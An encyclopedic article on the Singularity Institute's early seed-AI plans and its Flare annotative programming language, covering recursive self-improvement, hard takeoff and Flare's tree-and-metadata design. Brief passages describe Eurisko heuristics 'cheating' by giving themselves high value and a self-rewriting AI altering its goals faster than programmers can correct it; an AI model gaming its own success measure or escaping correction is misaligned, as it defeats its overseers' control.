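# The Singularity Institute's own AI design work: the Flare programming language and Levels of Organization in General Intelligence

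## The Singularity Institute and its plan to build a self-improving AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that set out in 2000 to build an artificial intelligence able to improve its own design. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and is now known mostly for its warnings about AI. The institute sponsored a programming language for the project, Flare, which it launched in July 2001. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a theory of the mind the AI was to have, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (LOGI), which he circulated in 2002. Neither led to a working AI, but both are detailed enough to show what people who meant to build such a machine thought it would take, about a decade before deep learning changed the field.

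### Founders, money and first purpose

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the institute in Atlanta, Georgia, with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. The Atkinses provided its early funding. Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky knew each other from the Extropy list, an online forum popular with transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities beyond their present limits.

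The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, but sources give different days. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July and names all three founders. The EA Forum entry names the same three, but it cites the timeline and so adds little. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an early Wikipedia article that survives as a blog post, gives 22 July and mentions only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins. The timeline is later and fuller, which is a weak reason to prefer 27 July, but the articles of incorporation would settle the question.

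In April 2001 the institute gained tax-exempt status and began to take donations. The Foresight Institute, a Californian organization concerned mainly with nanotechnology, relayed Yudkowsky's announcement in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. According to the announcement, the long-term aim was to "directly implement the Singularity", meaning the creation, by technology, of an intelligence greater than the human kind. The institute planned to do this by designing, developing and teaching the AI that would become the first to exceed human intelligence. It was also just beginning a side activity, persuading other AI projects to take care over their machines' goals. On its tax returns, the institute described its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Timelines Wiki dates that wording to 2000–2006, so the stated mission lasted longer than either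 design.

The institute was small and had little money. According to the Wikipedia article preserved as *Yudkowsky*, Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, was its second full-time employee, and Michael Wilson, who joined that June, was its second official researcher. By then LOGI was two years old and work on Flare had ended, so both designs come from a period when the institute was spread out over the internet and had one researcher, helped by volunteers. Most of its donors were transhumanists and futurists, and a fundraising drive from July to October 2004 raised $35,000.

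*SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, shows that the institute paid Yudkowsky grants for work on AI in 2002, 2003 and 2004, and ended 2004 with about $32,000 in hand. According to the filings, no public funds went into those grants, because he was an officer of the institute. That would fit with private backers paying for the design work, but the review has no figures for 2000 or 2001, when the institute opened and Flare began.

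### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

The institute wanted to build a "seed AI". In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. It starts out less capable than a human and is supposed to become more capable through this process. Yudkowsky was replying to someone who had ridiculed the fear of a seed AI turning on humanity. He wrote that he was not worried about that either, but that the other writer had misunderstood what a seed AI was for.

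LessWrong's *Seed AI* later defined a seed AI as a program that rewrites itself "without human intervention". This is stricter than the institute's early plan, since people were to teach the AI as well as design it, according to the 2001 announcement.

Whether such a loop gets anywhere depends on arithmetic that is easy to set out. Take a program whose only job is to find improvements in programs, and turn it on its own code. Call its ability at the start 1. In the first round it finds a change that makes it 10 percent better at the job, and the improved version, with ability 1.1, looks for the next change. If the gains in successive rounds are g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, then the ability after n rounds is

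A(n) = (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ).

The first gain is the same 10 percent in every row below. Only what follows it differs.

| How the gains run | Ability after 7 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Each is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | 1.21 | Never passes about 1.21 |
| They shrink slowly (10%, 10/2%, 10/3%, …) | 1.29 | No ceiling, but only about 2.1 after 1,000 rounds |
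| They stay at 10% | 1.95 | About 13,800 after 100 rounds |
| Each is twice the one before (10%, 20%, 40%, …) | 269 | Explodes |

A program may improve itself forever and still end up hardly better than it began. In the first row, the easy improvements come first, and later ones get harder to find faster than the program gets better at finding them. In the last row, each gain makes a larger one possible. Which row a real system would fall into depends on the problem of designing minds, not on the definition of a seed AI, and nobody in 2000 had measured how that problem behaves.

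How long each round takes matters as well as the number of rounds. Suppose the first search takes a month and a better program searches faster in proportion to its ability. With steady 10 percent gains, the second search takes 1/1.1 of a month, the third takes 1/1.21, and the endless series adds up to eleven months. In theory, even constant gains fit unlimited improvement into less than a year. In practice, the hardware has a top speed, or each round includes an experiment that takes a week no matter how clever the experimenter is.

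In his 1999 message, Yudkowsky wrote that the loop would stop either at the limit of the available hardware or when the AI became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, which he called "rapid infrastructure". The message does not cover the case in the first row of the table, where the loop stalls because the AI can find no more improvements.

The AI researcher J. S. Hall argues that even if humans can eventually create an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind can create another of the same level, it does not follow that either could improve itself without limit. He leaves open the possibility that human intelligence falls just short of what that would require. This logical point does not show that the gains would shrink, but it does mean that the case for runaway growth needs evidence beyond the possibility of human-level AI. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via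 Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analyzes the limits that computation itself places on self-improving software.

The idea of a threshold was older than the institute. The mathematician John von Neumann had written that machines above a critical size could build successors more complex than themselves, and that this process might become explosive.

### Hard takeoff and Friendly AI

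In a hard takeoff, a self-improving AI rises from human level or below to far above it in a very short time. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the time as "days or hours", while a table earlier in the same work gives "weeks or hours". A slow takeoff would take months or years. Yudkowsky planned for a hard takeoff partly because he thought it was the most likely outcome. He also thought it was the right case to design for even if it was unlikely, just as a bridge's engineer should allow for ten times the expected traffic and its accountant for half.

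Friendly AI is his name for an AI whose goals are benevolent to humans and stay that way. The term covers any design that produces such behavior, and he chose it to avoid suggesting that the solution was to copy the human instinct for friendship. A hard takeoff would make it very difficult to keep the goals benevolent, because an AI that rewrites itself many times in a week could also rewrite its goals, and its programmers would have little chance to notice and repair a mistake. The goals would have to survive every redesign, including changes the original programmers had never imagined.

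### Source code, interpreters and objects

Programmers write programs as text called source code, which a processor cannot run directly. An interpreter is a program that reads the source code and carries out its instructions as it goes. The main alternative is a compiler, which translates the whole text in advance into the processor's own instructions. Many languages also let the programmer group related data and procedures into an object, whose procedures are known as its methods. A thermostat object might hold a target temperature and the current reading, along with a method that compares them and switches on the heating.

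Yudkowsky uses a thermostat to explain the difference between "procedural" and "declarative" knowledge, which matters a great deal for a program meant to revise itself. Code that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74 holds the room at 73, though the number 73 may appear nowhere in the program. AI researchers call this knowledge procedural. If the program stores 73 as a "target temperature" and the code looks it up, the knowledge is declarative, and another part of the program can find it, reason about it and change it. The method for holding the temperature is still procedural, however. The program has no description of the fact that the heating comes on at 72, and could not predict it.

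An AI made largely of procedural knowledge could examine very little of itself. A seed AI is supposed to solve this by analyzing its own source code, which turns its procedures into something it can reason about. Some ordinary programming languages offer a limited form of this. Programmers call a language "reflective" if code can obtain information about code, such as a list of an object's methods, but this falls far short of understanding what the methods are for.

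### AI around 2000, and Eurisko

The institute's plan responded to AI that was largely symbolic and written by hand. Researchers represented knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and programs worked through the possibilities. The standard tool was the search tree. An empty tic-tac-toe board allows nine first moves and eight replies to each, which makes 72 positions after two moves, and a program that followed every branch could play perfectly. For larger games, programmers added heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising branches. Yudkowsky described Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a glorified search tree that won essentially by brute force. Researchers were also training neural networks, on a scale that is tiny by present standards. The classic language of symbolic AI was Lisp. Lisp programs are nested lists, like the data they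 work on, so one piece of Lisp can easily take apart or assemble another. Douglas Lenat used this property in Eurisko, a program he described in print in 1983. When the institute began, Eurisko was the best-known example of an AI that modified its own rules.

Eurisko consisted almost entirely of heuristics, some of which acted on other heuristics and on themselves. One such change turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes", which is sometimes more useful. The mechanism was cruder than this example suggests. According to Yudkowsky, who never found the source code and worked from Lenat's papers, the heuristics were arbitrary pieces of Lisp, and Eurisko made new ones by splicing, altering and combining old ones. Many of the results crashed, and Eurisko discarded them.

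Yudkowsky called Eurisko in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, but said it lacked general intelligence and was far from being able to understand and rework the whole of itself. He also described its parts as "crystalline", meaning that the system depended so heavily on each small component that a single error could break it. He noted that a piece of the program could "cheat" by assigning itself a high value without doing anything useful. He treated this as an early case of a general danger for self-modifying systems, that the internal measure of success replaces the goal.

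### Two designs for one machine

Flare was to be a programming language in which programs and data were both trees that other code could read and extend. The institute drew up its specifications with seed AI in mind. LOGI described the mind that someone would then have to write. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute releases Levels of Organization* quoted the institute's description of the paper as its "shot" at a general theory of intelligence, with a discussion of seed AI in the last part. The paper appeared in print only as Yudkowsky (2007), a chapter of more than a hundred pages in a volume on artificial general intelligence. It describes a mind in five levels, each built on the one below: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Flare belonged to the code level, and could at most give an AI code that was easier to examine and change. The understanding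 needed to change that code well would have to come from the four levels above.

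## The plans that came before: 1998 to 2001

Both designs grew out of two long documents that Yudkowsky wrote before the institute existed. "Coding a Transhuman AI" described the mind he wanted to build, and "The Plan to Singularity" described the tools, money and industry its builders would need. He worked backwards from the finished mind, so he thought of Flare last even though it was the first step in the plan.

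### Domain modules and the world-model

Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* on 7 September 1998, when it was 210 kilobytes long and about half finished. It began as an answer to the philosopher Max More, who had questioned whether human-level AI would lead to AI beyond the human level.

Its basic unit is the "domdule", short for domain module, a part of the AI that deals with one kind of subject matter. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) lists four abilities that a domdule gives the AI: to represent its domain, to notice things in it, to understand them and to invent. One of the paper's examples is a domdule for analyzing a company's cash flow. To represent the domain, the AI needs data structures that mirror its elements, such as payments with dates and amounts. To notice things, it runs "codelets", short pieces of code that attach simple facts to those structures, perhaps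 that one customer always pays late. To understand, it connects such facts to causes and goals, for example by working out that the late payments are why the company cannot cover its wages in March. To invent, it starts from the goal and designs something that meets it, such as a new billing schedule.

The programmer would write only the cash-flow part. "Architectural" domdules would provide causal analysis, comparison and planning for every domain, and a shared world-model would connect all the domdules. An AI that had learned to look for anomalies in one domain could, with some experience, look for them in cash flow. Yudkowsky thought, however, that in the earliest version two domdules might work together only if the designer of one knew about the other.

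Yudkowsky blamed what he called the "general reasoning" fallacy for keeping AI researchers away from domain-specific thinking for decades. His model for doing better was David Marr's theory of vision. In Marr's theory, vision proceeds in stages from a flat image through a "2½-D" sketch to solid objects, and each stage extracts features from the one before. Yudkowsky credited Marr with inventing domdules in advance, and wrote that AI now needed "2.5D code". He presumably meant similar layers between the characters of a program and its purpose.

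Yudkowsky called a symbol grounded if these same layers linked it to the data it describes. If an AI's symbol for "loop" is linked only to other symbols, the AI can manipulate the word but can't find a loop in a real program. He contrasted grounding with both bare symbols and statistical methods, and he expected people to write the layers as ordinary code.

Self-enhancement depended in particular on the domdule for source code. Yudkowsky wrote that humans have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a human programmer is like a blind painter who places a picture's dots one at a time. An AI with a codic cortex could see structure in its own code. The complete seed AI, which he named Elisson, would also have "better thinking" as an explicit goal and would judge possible designs for a mind against it. The measure of better thinking was how well it represented, predicted and manipulated reality.

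Yudkowsky argued briefly that such an AI could invent as well as tidy up. He reasoned that a massive search through all possible designs would, in theory, find any innovation, so a self-modifying mind that understood search trees should be able to innovate in practice. This argument is much weaker than it looks, because even a 100-bit program is one of about 10³⁰ possibilities, and every extra bit doubles that number. Nearly all the difficulty is in knowing where to look, and understanding search trees does not solve that.

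### An AI industry built on open source

Yudkowsky had the idea for the plan before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he saw how Flare, until then a collection of programming tricks, could lead to a seed AI. He published version 1.0 of the plan on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines Wiki.

Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that superhuman AI had to arrive before it. He also thought that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he wanted to spread the work across an industry, as with the World Wide Web, where a few people wrote the open protocols and everyone else supplied the pages.

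Volunteers and the institute would develop the core architecture, Aicore, as open-source software, while companies would write domdules for their own needs and sell them. To give companies a reason to take part, Yudkowsky proposed a modest product, an AI that helped programmers find mistakes and change old code. He wrote that computing took up half of all capital spending in the United States and that many large software projects stalled, and he expected such an AI to pay for itself. It would need the same understanding of programs that a seed AI needs to work on itself, so commercial demand would move the technology toward a seed AI.

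Patents threatened this scheme because an American patent lasts twenty years and the deadline was ten years away. Yudkowsky's remedy was a license he called "patentleft", which would require anyone who built on Aicore to let the open-source versions use any patented idea that came out of the work.

### From Flare Zero to the self-optimizing compiler

The timeline alternates between Flare and Aicore, with each line meant to help the other along.

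The plan begins with Flare Zero, a cut-down version of the language with 50 to 80 percent of the intended functionality. It was meant to make some complex programs much easier to write, especially those that have to follow rules designed for people. It was also meant to help the institute, because a programming language could attract users and volunteers quickly, while an AI project might produce no visible results for years. Someone other than Yudkowsky could also run the language project.

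Work on Aicore One, nicknamed Chrystalyn, could go on at the same time in Python. It would have domdules, a goal system and about as much ability to modify itself as Eurisko, but it would not be able to learn new domains on its own or redesign its architecture. Programmers would write its codelets by hand. Yudkowsky hoped it would match or exceed Eurisko's results in code that anyone could run. He also hoped it would spot bugs, convert data between formats and move programs between operating systems.

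Flare One would be the first full version of the language. It would store a program's state (everything the program holds in memory while it runs) in the same open form as its code, which would help programs examine themselves as they ran. It would also divide work among several processors, though Yudkowsky warned that a program written this way might run ten times slower on a single processor. By then, Aicore would be part of the programmer's editing tools, helping with debugging and with the knock-on effects of each change.

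Flare Two would build the AI into the language itself. Libraries are collections of ready-made functions that programmers rely on, such as those for reading a database. Flare Two would turn each library into a domdule by adding labels that told the AI what each function did, its consequences and its usual purpose. The AI could then work out how to use the library from a goal alone, and notice when a programmer was misusing it.

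Aicore Two would be written entirely in Flare and would include the most popular domdules in its core. It would come with a "Planetary AI Pool", through which copies of the AI around the world would exchange what they had learned. If one person's word processor found a useful trick, another's could download it and try it. Yudkowsky did allow for diminishing returns here, worrying that the pool might produce all its interesting results in the first two days.

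The next step, "scalable software", was meant to keep manufacturers making the processors that a seed AI would eventually need by the thousand. Most programs gain little from a faster machine once they run smoothly, but Deep Blue played better chess the more computing power IBM gave it. If ordinary software also improved with more computing power, people would keep buying faster machines.

All this led up to the self-optimizing compiler. After some years, Aicore would have domdules for understanding the logic of programs in Flare and other languages. It could then translate any of those programs into Flare, and translate Flare into machine code that ran as fast as anything a human wrote. This would let an AI written in a slow, readable language run at full speed. The AI could also read machine code as easily as source code, so it could read every part of its own program.

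But compilation alone gives limited self-improvement. If a compiler makes itself twice as fast without changing what it does, a second pass produces the same code as the first, only sooner. To improve further, the AI has to find a better method, which requires the understanding that the earlier steps were supposed to provide. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, since he expected the compiler to produce a superbly optimized design with perhaps a few new tricks, but not a wholly new design. A new design would require another version of Aicore, whose domdules learned to connect themselves, and then the Elisson project, which he called the deepest research humanity would ever face.

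He did not expect Elisson to pause at human level. He argued that human intelligence stopped where it did because of how evolution works, and that nothing about a self-modifying program would make it level off at the same point. This is a reasonable argument against a plateau exactly at human level, but the program could still level off far below it.

### Three stages and a private team

The plan lasted eight months. Timelines Wiki dates Yudkowsky's decision to mark large parts of it obsolete to 1 September 2000. According to a new note at the top of the document, an AI industry might be unnecessary, the institute did not currently plan to work by open source, and a private research team would design a seed AI in three stages, replacing the whole timeline. The old strategy remained as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

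Yudkowsky gave a better understanding of seed AI as his reason, and he referred readers to the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". He had rushed it out for a conference in May 2000, announcing in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". The 1998 version's table of contents starts with seed AI and moves through grounding and self-enhancement before reaching domdules. Yudkowsky's notice to the Foresight Institute, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, described the new version as an account of how to build a general intelligence and of the particular problems of an AI that modifies itself. Version 2.2 followed in September. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay on his forecasting record, quotes the accompanying claim that it was "the first serious attempt" to design an AI that could become smarter than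 humans.

By 2001, the work was titled "General Intelligence and Seed AI", with general intelligence now named first. In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort of building a seed AI, with 10 percent each for self-improvement and Friendliness.

The private team still had to build the general intelligence that an entire industry had been expected to work towards. The institute had not yet tried out the theory in code, so it was weak evidence that a few people could succeed.

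The first tasks in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a mailing-list message of 5 August, were concrete. The programmers would build parts that worked in isolation and then have the AI produce a single "choreographed" thought. They would choose the thought in advance and debug the AI's general machinery until it produced that thought, without writing any special code for it.

After that, they would write by hand a symbol for "three billiard balls" that the AI could use both to recognize three balls and to imagine them. Later they would delete the symbol and put the AI in a simulated world where the idea was obvious and useful, to see whether the AI formed it again by itself. This is a good test because it separates a concept the AI has learned from one that somebody typed in. The track ends with the AI forming the concept of "number" unaided, which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely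 difficult.

Two other tracks ran in parallel. In one, thoughts would start as fixed patterns with a few blanks for symbols and end up as free as grammatical sentences. In the other, one thought would trigger the next until the AI was deliberating. He guessed optimistically that programmers could teach the AI tic-tac-toe once it could string together thoughts from ready-made patterns. A simple search tree could already play the game perfectly, so the achievement would be in how the AI played it. Symbols, thoughts and deliberation later became the top three of LOGI's five levels, with symbols renamed concepts.

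The message also describes three stages, probably the ones the note had in mind:

1. The programmers reach for general intelligence, while the AI modifies itself only in unintelligent ways, as Eurisko did.
2. The AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design and rewrites itself in machine code.
3. The AI's skills, especially at design, rise to human level through teaching or extra hardware, until it passes that level.

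The second stage still includes self-optimizing compilation, but the AI now does it for itself instead of using a product that thousands of programmers had already improved.

Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff here as beginning when the AI is on a path of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He thought this would probably happen late, but he would not rely on it. He wrote that he knew of many abilities that should be sufficient for a takeoff, but not which of them were necessary. An AI might take off without some ability that humans need, so the programmers could not count on a missing ability to prevent a takeoff. They therefore had to finish the work on Friendliness before the takeoff began.

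### The dates

The original plan aimed for 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky said these were deadlines for beating nanotechnology, not the most likely years. He hoped to release Flare Zero as open source within six months to a year and to have a first impressive demonstration of Aicore in two to three years. He did not expect many users before the fourth year, which left six years for everything else, including Elisson. He called all these times wild guesses.

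*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a secondary source, reports a later forecast that the institute's "final stage AI" would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The essay dates this belief to 2001 "and possibly later". The phrase "final stage" fits the three-stage plan better than the long Aicore timeline, and this also suggests that the forecast was made after September 2000. The forecast came with a warning that it was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

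Even so, the forecast was bolder than the plan. The plan had set a deadline of around 2010 for an industry-wide effort, while the forecast wrongly gave those years as the most likely time for a small private team to finish.

### An objection to Flare

In April 2001, Adrian Tymes pointed out on the Extropians list that the plan seemed to need Flare to get a seed AI past its first stages. The plan assumed that Flare solved the problems Yudkowsky said it solved, but nobody had published a specification for the language, so it was hard to see how.

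Yudkowsky admitted in the plan that he had over half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design. He accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" (vaporware is software that people promote before it exists).

Brian Atkins replied on 19 April because Yudkowsky was likely to be away at a Foresight gathering. Atkins warned that many of the documents on Yudkowsky's site were partly out of date, and that only those on the institute's site were sure to be current. He wrote that the institute did not intend to rely on Flare. It planned to start programming the AI in Python late that year and switch if Flare became usable. Work on a specification might begin in the summer, after which a full-time manager would take over. If nobody ever built Flare, the institute could probably "struggle along" with existing languages.

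This answered the worry about depending on Flare, but did not explain how Flare would do what Yudkowsky had promised. Tymes had not misread the plan. Yudkowsky had written in it that Flare was not on the critical path, the steps that nobody can skip, but also that a seed AI would need a self-optimizing compiler and that the compiler would need Flare.

Yudkowsky was still ambivalent about Flare in August, two weeks after the institute launched it. In a message on milestones, he wrote that the milestones had "nothing to do with Flare" and that the language did not shape the AI, but he also called Flare necessary. The early milestones support Atkins's view better, since a programmer could have attempted the billiard balls in Python.

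## How Flare was to store programs and data

In July 2001 the institute published the first technical documents on Flare, which gave Adrian Tymes part of the explanation he had asked for. The Singularity Institute (2001) described its overview for programmers as a rapid, informal and incomplete list of ideas. The specification was not final and no interpreter existed. The overview described Flare in the present tense only because the future tense was awkward.

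The institute proposed Flare as the first "annotative" programming language. An annotation is information attached to an existing part of a program, such as an object, a number or a line of code, without disturbing it. Any Flare program could find an annotation, read it and act on it, whereas an interpreter skips the comments that programmers put in source code. The institute thought that annotative programming could succeed object-oriented programming, because people constantly note facts about things and use them later in decisions made elsewhere. This argument was an analogy with human thinking, and the institute had no working programs to support it.

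### Trees and lists

XML, the Extensible Markup Language, is a standard way to write structured data as text. Each piece of data, called an element, sits between an opening and a closing tag that bear its name, and elements can contain other elements. *Idioms of Flare*, a companion to the overview, uses a human with arms and legs as its example:

```
<human>
  <arms>2</arms>
  <legs>2</legs>
</human>
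```

This is a tree, with "human" at the root and a branch for each property. A program that needs the number of arms looks for the branch called "arms". If somebody adds a branch for the person's name, the program still finds "arms", even if the new branch comes first.

The institute mainly compared Flare with Lisp and its nested lists. A Lisp programmer could write the same person as `(human 2 2)`, where the first number counts arms and the second counts legs. If another programmer inserts a social status of 19 before those numbers, the list becomes `(human 19 2 2)`, which describes a person with nineteen arms. Lisp code has the same weakness. In `(plus 2 2)`, Lisp takes the first item as the operation and the rest as numbers to add, so a note added to the list would be treated as one or the other. According to the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), an item's role in a list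 depends on its position, while in Flare it depends on the item's name and metadata.

That is a good argument against bare lists, but Lisp programmers can also write a property list, such as `(human :arms 2 :legs 2)`, in which each value follows its name. Adding `:status 19` to it does no harm. Flare also had to rely on position in places, since the statements of a procedure have to run in order. Flare's advantage is clearer for code than for data, because an ordinary Lisp expression has nowhere to put a note.

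### Annotations in their own planes

Names can also cause problems. Suppose a module (a separately written part of a program) called "society" has to record a social status of 19 for a human called Bob. The "people" module, which defines humans, might already use "status" to record whether Bob is married. Even if the name is unused, a routine that prints all of Bob's properties would now print one its author didn't expect.

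Flare's remedy is the plane, a named compartment for one module's annotations:

```
<human>
  <name>Bob Smith</name>
  <arms>2</arms>
  <legs>2</legs>
  <p-society>
    <status>19</status>
  </p-society>
</human>
```

Programmers would write `bob%society.status = 19` instead of typing the `p-society` tag, and inside the society module they could leave out the plane's name. This short form is `person%.status` in the overview but `bob.%status` in *Idioms of Flare*, so the basic notation was unsettled. An ordinary listing of Bob's properties would omit the plane, and code in the people module would access the status only if it was written to look for planes.

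An annotation is itself an element, so it can have annotations too. If a "census" module needed to record when somebody last checked Bob's status, its programmer could write `bob%society.status%census.year = 2001`. The tree would then hold:

```
<status><p-census><year>2001</year></p-census>19</status>
```

A program that asked for the status would still get 19.

The text of the tree does not show whether the 2 in "arms" is a number or the character "2". The interpreter determines this from the metadata, which describes what kind of thing an element is. The people module declares that a human's "arms" holds a number, and the society module does the same for "status". The metadata depends on where the element is in the tree, so "arms" inside a different object could be an inventory of weapons.

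Flare programs could read or annotate this description by adding a caret to the name. The line `bob.arms^.location = "upper"` goes from Bob's arms to the general description of arms and adds a note there that they belong to the upper body. All humans share that description, so the note applies to everyone's arms. If an alien class had the same note on "tentacles", one short procedure could handle all upper limbs without listing the classes that have them. *Idioms of Flare* warns that this example is not good Flare, partly because a note like "location" should go in a plane.

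The institute called the benefit of all this "innocence". Two pieces of code are modular if they can work together without depending on each other's internal details, and innocent if they can do so even though neither programmer has heard of the other's code. Ideally, someone could drop twenty modules written by twenty strangers into a folder and have a working application, though the institute admitted this would happen "rarely if ever".

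Planes solve only part of that problem. They stop the society module from accidentally overwriting another module's status, but a module written by a stranger can use the value 19 only if its author knows what the scale measures and which end is the top. The strangers still have to agree on a shared standard, which is much harder than keeping names separate.

### The same annotation in Python

Python programmers can add a property to most objects at any time, so `bob.status = 19` already looks like an annotation. The Singularity Institute found three faults with this approach in its overview.

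In Python, the name "status" is a piece of text that labels a value. It has no metadata, so a program cannot look up what kind of thing a status is. C++ and Java let programmers describe an object's properties in advance, but typically don't let them add new ones while the program is running.

The 19 is a plain number in Python, so a programmer would have to replace it with an object before attaching a further note, such as the census year. But several parts of a program may refer to the same object. If Bob's "employer" property refers to a company, a note on the company appears wherever the company does. The date Bob joined belongs to his link with the company, and Python has no place for a note on that link. In Flare, the link would be an element of Bob, and a programmer could annotate it separately.

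Names can also collide if the society and people modules both define "status", and one value can then overwrite the other. Python code that examines an object's properties may also mistake the annotation for part of the object.

Programmers can get around all three. They can choose long names such as `society_status` and keep a separate table for descriptions and notes on notes. The institute replied that this would be reinventing Flare badly, like writing C++ programs in C, because only code by the same author could find the notes. This is a fair argument for a common standard, but it does not show that programmers need a new language. Python later addressed part of the first complaint. Since version 3.6, released in 2016, it has let programmers attach descriptions to a class's properties for other code to read.

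### Parents and classes

Flare objects could also borrow properties from one another. In an example in *Idioms of Flare*, a mother has the surname Ridley and her daughter has none. The programmer then makes the mother the daughter's "parent", a technical relation that any two Flare objects can have. After that, when the daughter lacks a property, the interpreter looks for it on the mother.

| Step | Stored on the mother | Stored on the daughter | Daughter's surname when read |
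|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gets a surname | Ridley | Nothing | None: the lookup fails |
| The mother becomes the daughter's parent | Ridley | Nothing | Ridley |
| The daughter gets her own surname | Ridley | Miller | Miller |
| The programmer deletes the daughter's own surname | Ridley | Nothing | Ridley |

A program can read a value that a child inherits from its parent, but writing to that value changes only the child. If a daughter inherits the surname Ridley from her mother and a program sets the daughter's surname to Smith, the program creates a surname on the daughter and leaves the mother's unchanged.

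In most object-oriented languages, the class determines both which properties an object has and which methods it can use. In Flare, the class supplied only the metadata, such as the rule that a human has arms and that "arms" holds a number. The methods were stored on a separate object, the class's default parent, from which each human inherited them. To give one human, Bob, an unusual way of walking, a programmer would store a new walking method on Bob himself, which would override the inherited one. Changing what "arms" meant for Bob alone would be harder. The split makes sense because a new method on Bob need not disrupt anyone else's code, whereas the interpreter needs the metadata to interpret the data it finds. Programmers who had no use for the distinction could ignore it and treat Flare as an ordinary object-oriented language.

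Parenting was less novel than the rest. *Idioms of Flare* says that parenting was not unique to Flare, but its author had seen it only in MOO, a language for building text-based virtual worlds. The language Self had used the same idea since the 1980s. Objects also inherit this way in JavaScript, which was already in most web browsers by 2001.

### FlareCode and FlareSpeak

Flare programs were to be trees like Bob, with elements for procedures, methods, variables and classes, so a programmer could attach a note to a single statement as easily as to a person. The stored tree was called FlareCode. Few people would want to write programs as XML, so programmers would work in FlareSpeak, which looked much like Python, and their editing software would convert it into FlareCode.

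Flare was to save only a program's tree on disk, and the editor would generate the FlareSpeak text from it whenever a programmer opened the program. If Flare had saved both, a change to one could have left the other out of date. This problem matters more in an annotative language than in most, because programs as well as people could add annotations to the tree, and a saved text would not include them.

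The same program could also look different to different people. One editor might show the keywords in Chinese or Arabic while the file stored them in English. A comment could be a voice recording with a transcript, and an editor that could not play the recording would show the transcript. To keep programs portable, the institute required every editor to be able to display any valid FlareCode.

Others had similar ideas. In *JavaML*, Badros described an XML form of Java source code for programming tools, which otherwise have to work out a program's structure from plain text. Greg Wilson, like Flare's designers, wanted to separate how a program is stored from how it is displayed. In *Extensible Programming Slashdotted (Unfortunately)* (2005), he complained that readers of his article on the subject thought he expected programmers to type XML tags.

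### The dispute over XML

Samantha Atkins, an experienced programmer, objected to XML on the Extropians list in April 2001. She wrote that XML was meant for distributing data, that it was repetitive and inefficient, and that Lisp's property lists and similar structures already offered what Flare needed. She stood by the objection when the institute published the Flare documents in July.

Yudkowsky replied that by XML he meant an extensible tree whose parts have metadata. The angle brackets mattered only when a program was saved to disk or when someone inspected Flare's internals. Atkins answered that Lisp could annotate more richly, and that translating between FlareSpeak and XML would waste computing time that an AI could not spare. Just over an hour later, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the interpreter to run the tree directly, so FlareSpeak would exist only while a human was looking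 at the code. He had written two small interpreters that ran trees this way. They were not especially efficient, but he did not find them too slow.

But Yudkowsky's account of what he meant by XML weakens the case for using it, since a tree with named parts and metadata does not need XML. The overview called the existence of a standard text format "pure gravy". XML did offer many tools and people who could use them, and a list member who signed as "Reason" defended it on those grounds. Lisp could have this practical advantage too. Repenning and Ioannidou's *X-expressions in XMLisp* describes building XML into Lisp so that Lisp's editors and debuggers could handle it. A blogger who had once been impressed by Flare's annotations and metadata called the advantages of its XML "purported" after learning Lisp, in *The flare programming language* (2011).

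Atkins objected to hierarchy because each element in a tree sits inside exactly one other, while much of what an AI has to represent is a network of relations with no natural top. Yudkowsky answered that Flare had references, links from one element to any other, which can form networks and loops. Bob's employer, for example, would be a reference to a company stored elsewhere in the tree. References were also two-way, so a program could start from the company and find every element that referred to it. This answer largely meets the objection for people and companies, but it is less convincing for an image, where one annotation may cover scattered pixels and overlap with several others, so that no single branch can contain it. Flare's designers considered a special data type for such cases, with a separate list of annotations for every pixel, but thought it inelegant.

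### Could Lisp have done it?

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Flare vs LISP*, argued that Lisp lacked namespacing, the means of keeping identical names apart. For example, he wanted the word "sentence" to have different metadata in a "prison" object and a "speech" object. The example does not hold for Common Lisp, the main dialect of the time. Its "packages" keep one module's "sentence" apart from another's, and its object system lets two classes define properties with the same name differently. *Goals of Flare* acknowledges that its author had substantial experience of C++ but "none whatsoever" of Lisp.

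The same message gives a better example, in which one Flare module could add data to another module's object, the language would protect that data, and a third module could find out what it was. Lisp programmers could build such a system, but other people's code would not follow its conventions unless everybody adopted it. Flare would have made those conventions part of the language from the start.

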